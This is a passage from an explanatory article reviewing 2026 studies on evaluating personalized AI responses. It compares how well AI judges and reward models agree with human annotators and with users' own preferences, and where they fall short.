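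The annotators also agreed with one another more than a random group would have. The researchers tried out seven, removed two whose answers were far from the others', and kept three who agreed moderately well. This is a normal way to get consistent labels, but it can remove the individual differences that personalization is supposed to serve.

### Comparing personalized and generic responses

In the last stage, the five models wrote responses using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators compared each response with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral, and gave a separate rating for each relevant fact. In 54.6 percent of cases, they rated the personalized response only as good as the generic one or worse. Their average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization.

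This is still a weak result for the models, which already had the right facts and only needed to use them well. The rating question also drew attention to those facts by asking annotators which response they preferred, given that the user had a certain trait. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral, while personalization made Qwen3.5's and Gemma 4's responses worse.

The same five models also served as judges. Their average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, so all of them overestimated the benefit of personalization. Their correlations with the annotators' average rating ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Llama had both the highest correlation and the most inflated ratings, so a judge can rate responses much too high and still rank them relatively well.

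A correlation of 0.38 sounds poor, but the annotators' own ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another. If a fourth person agreed with the three annotators as well as they agree among themselves, that person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average:

0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3) ≈ 0.44

The best AI judges are therefore not far behind another human annotator at ordering the responses.

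The study's main limit is that the annotators were not the users, so it never observed a user's own preference between two responses. The annotators read about a user's traits and imagined what that person would like in response to prompts the person had never written. A WildChat user might have found an apparently irrelevant fact important, or disliked a response that the annotators thought was well tailored. The researchers agree that the user would ideally be the judge.

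### Why some AI judges reward a mention

Some personalized responses open with a phrase like "Given your interest in machine learning" and then give the same advice anyone would get. Several of the open-weight judges gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a user's trait. The annotators rated responses with and without such mentions almost the same (a difference of 0.03 points), while GPT-5.4 rated those with mentions 0.07 points lower and Claude rated them 0.39 points lower.

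A judge that looks for signs of personalization will tend to reward a response for mentioning something about the user, because a mention is easier to spot than real adaptation. Adaptation is hard to see without working out what the response would have looked like for someone else. The judge in the blogger study similarly favored conspicuous traits.

Models that mention traits more often when writing also seem to reward such mentions more when judging. The researchers ranked the five models on both tendencies, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. With five models, that means the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours. A benchmark with such a judge may therefore favour models that write as the judge does. Five models are few, though, and responses with mentions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Comparing responses that are identical except for an added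 mention would be a cleaner test.

### Checking an evaluator against users' choices

Testing an AI judge on choices that users made for themselves can make it more trustworthy. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did this with a reward model trained on user feedback. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts based on conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Each prompt comes with a user profile covering seven attributes, including age group, region, schooling, phone price and how often the user likes or dislikes responses. Seven assistants answered every prompt twice, once with the profile and once without.

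The reward model chose the unpersonalized response in 62.5 percent of comparisons when it wasn't given the user's profile, and in 54.8 percent when it was given the true profile. The apparent value of personalization therefore depends on what information the evaluator has about the user.

Hong and colleagues also gave the reward model a scrambled profile, which removed 57 percent of this 7.7-point shift, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile. The other 3.3 points remained with the scrambled profile, perhaps because any profile makes an evaluator favour responses that look personalized. Even with the right profile, the unpersonalized response won more than half the time.

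This may have as much to do with the profiles as with personalization in general. A typical profile describes a well-educated adult in a big city who uses AI heavily and tends to be critical, which gives an assistant little idea of what the person would like. Most of the assistants shortened their responses when given a profile, and those that shortened them more did worse. GPT-5.5 didn't systematically shorten its responses, and it was the only assistant for which the reward model preferred the personalized version in all five groups of users. Profiles were also more useful at the start of a conversation, where personalized responses won 50.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 41.2 percent when there was earlier dialogue.

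All of these preferences come from the reward model, so the results depend on how well it predicts what users prefer. Hong and colleagues tested it on 800 pairs of responses labeled with the user's preference. In some pairs, the user had chosen between the two responses. In others, the user had asked for a new response, and the researchers assumed that the user preferred the replacement. The reward model matched 76.9 percent of these preferences without the profile and 81.9 percent with it. Eighteen general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges without the profile, matched only 55 to 65 percent.

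Ten human annotators, who also didn't see the profile, matched 82.7 percent of the choices. Outsiders can therefore predict most of these choices from the conversation alone, which suggests that the pairs mainly test what people in general would like. The profile helped the reward model most on pairs where the preferred response had a more suitable style, raising its accuracy from 62 to 76 percent. Reversing all seven attributes in the profile changed the model's accuracy by about 7 points, so the profile's content did matter.

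These tests make the reward model more credible than an unchecked AI judge, but they don't fully validate its assessment of personalization. The reward model had trained on the same kind of user feedback, which gave it an advantage over the general-purpose models. The researchers had also sorted the pairs by why one response was better, which probably favoured pairs with a clear reason. Most importantly, users weren't choosing between personalized and unpersonalized versions of a response, so a reward model could do well on the 800 pairs and still misjudge that comparison.

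### Recognizing too little personalization

A mother looking for a gym has said several times that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy. When she later asks whether her daughter could use the gym's nutrition station, the assistant says it is a solid option for kids. The response is fluent and friendly, and nothing in it shows that it ignores the allergy.

This is one of 403 invented scenarios in *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI judges can recognize good and bad uses of a user's history. Each scenario has one appropriate response and one with a deliberate error. A judge reads the history and a single response, then decides whether the response uses the history appropriately, too little or too much. The researchers tested five AI judges but withheld the results of one, Claude Opus 4.6, from the public version of the paper.

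Two graduate students did the same task on 100 of the scenarios. These are the shares of errors that people and AI judges recognized, and the shares of appropriate responses they wrongly rejected:

| Judge | Too little personalization (%) | Too much personalization (%) | Appropriate responses rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, average | 94.4 | 56.3 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 26.0 |
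| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |

The students were far better than any reported judge at noticing too little personalization. The table has only 36 such cases, but the difference from each of the four judges is still significant.

The judges often saw that something was wrong with the personalization but got the direction backwards. On the full benchmark, they labelled 26.6 percent of the responses with too little personalization as having too much. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation barely improved their results. Apparently they could find the information but had trouble working out how it should affect the response. PrefEval's judge has an easier task, because it receives the relevant preference and only has to check the response against it.

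The students did worse than two of the four judges at recognizing too much personalization. In one scenario, the user goes only to concerts by original artists, never tribute acts. When the user later wants a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, the assistant recommends "the original Osteria Barolo" and compares the choice to the user's rule about concerts. The designers count the comparison as an error, but people might disagree about whether it is charming or odd. The students may have overlooked such remarks or not minded them.

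The labels in *PersEvalBench* come from the design of each scenario, so agreement with them doesn't show what a user would prefer. This matters little in the peanut allergy scenario, since any parent would want the assistant to remember the allergy, but in the restaurant scenario the user could disagree with the label.

### A study with 90 percent agreement

Some researchers have found that AI judges agree with people very well. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) used questions from URS Bench, an existing collection of user queries. Nine computer science graduate students saw a user profile and two responses to the same question, then picked the one that was "more personalized and useful". They made 419 judgments. An AI judge agreed with the majority of the students 90 percent of the time, with a κ of 0.80.

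The question the judges answered probably made agreement easier. When judges are asked which response is "more personalized", mentioning the user's hobby counts in a response's favour, whether or not the user would want it there. One model in the study answered a question about hazardous incidents by relating it to the user's interest in *Barbie*. Li and colleagues list this as a failure, but a judge could reasonably call it the more personalized response.

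The responses also differed in quality because they came from two small models before and after fine-tuning. With the new profiles, fine-tuning raised the AI judge's average score for one of them, Qwen3 8B, from 5.6 to 7.3 out of 10, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Seeing two responses together also helps. The judges in *PersEvalBench* picked the appropriate response over the faulty one 89 percent of the time when they could compare them. When they scored the responses separately, they scored the appropriate one higher in only 63 percent of pairs, mostly because of ties.

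A majority vote also removes much of the disagreement between people. Suppose each of three students picks the generally better response 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority then picks it about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A judge that always picks the generally better response will agree with the majority more often than with any single student. This is a drawback for personalization because some of the disagreement removed could be a difference in taste.

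Other studies suggest that agreement between human annotators and AI judges depends heavily on what the annotators are asked. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators used the AI judge's guidelines to look for defined problems, such as irrelevant personalization. They agreed with the judge in 71 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the annotator and the problem. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators predicted which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, and agreement with the AI judges was 59 percent.

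| Study | Question | Whose answer | Agreement with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* | Does the response have this problem? | Individual annotators | 71–97% |
| Li and colleagues | Which response is more personalized and useful? | Majority of students | 90% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Which system would the user find more satisfying? | Individual annotators | 59% |
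| Hong and colleagues | Which response did the user prefer? | Users | 55–65% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer would you prefer to receive? | Users | 58% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different models and responses, some pairs were much harder than others, and only some questions allowed ties. Still, the AI judges did best when people applied a description to a text and worse when the answer depended on what a particular user wanted.

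People find it difficult to judge personalized responses too. The annotators who predicted users' satisfaction agreed with each other in only 47.4 percent of cases, less often than they agreed with the AI judges. Much of the disagreement involved ties. With ties excluded, annotators agreed with each other 65.1 percent of the time and with the judges 76.3 percent of the time. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions from the perspective of somebody else's persona. On the personalized questions, they agreed with each other 40 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, but there were very few comparisons. They described the work as exhausting, and several said they had skimmed long responses.

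An AI judge that disagrees with such annotators may therefore predict the user at least as well as they do, and one that agrees may share their mistakes.

### Asking the users themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants judged answers to their own questions, GPT-5.2 predicted their clear preferences with 58.1 percent accuracy. Always choosing the unpersonalized answer would have been right 55 percent of the time. Giving an evaluator the user's personal facts could make it less accurate. One reward model's accuracy was 52.9 percent with those facts and 58.8 percent without them. With the facts, it chose the personalized answer in 81.1 percent of cases, far more often than the participants did, whereas without them it leaned towards the unpersonalized answer. As in *UXBench Pro*, the evaluator favoured personalization more when it knew about the user, but here the participants'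 choices show that it favoured it too much.

Participants' choices also depended on which model wrote the answers. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred Claude Opus 5's personalized answers to its unpersonalized ones by 48.1 to 36.5 percent, with the rest ties, and GPT-5.2's by 44.1 to 34.9 percent. But they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's unpersonalized answers, by 59.5 to 30.7 percent. So personalization seemed to help when some models did it, although it brought no benefit on average.

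Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared both kinds of evaluation on one system. Their tool infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor a literature report, and writes the report after the researcher approves or changes the suggestions. It did well with simulated users and AI judges. The team then watched 21 computer scientists use it on their own questions for up to 90 minutes each.

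The participants were satisfied with 73 percent of what they rated. Their complaints included nine common problems that no automatic measure had covered. For example, some profiles applied a claim from one paper to all of a person's work, and some suggestions would have made the report too narrow. A few participants rejected a suggestion because they didn't trust the tool to carry it out, a reason that no judge could find in the text.

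Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four AI judges could predict the participants' satisfaction. The judges had the same context as the participants, a definition of each problem, and six examples. None did significantly better than a rule that always predicts satisfaction. The test was fairly hard, because it paired each output that a participant disliked with a very similar one that the same person liked. A judge trained on many such ratings might do better.

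The study isn't an argument against personalization. In an earlier trial, all five participants preferred the tailored reports to generic ones. They had edited their profiles and chosen how to tailor the reports, so they had much more control than someone whose assistant decides what to remember without telling them.

Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that only two included studies of real end users. Seventeen used AI judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Users' own ratings also have limits. Balepur and colleagues point out that people find it hard to predict how useful a report will be, and recommend following users for longer and recording what they do with the report, such as which citations they open.
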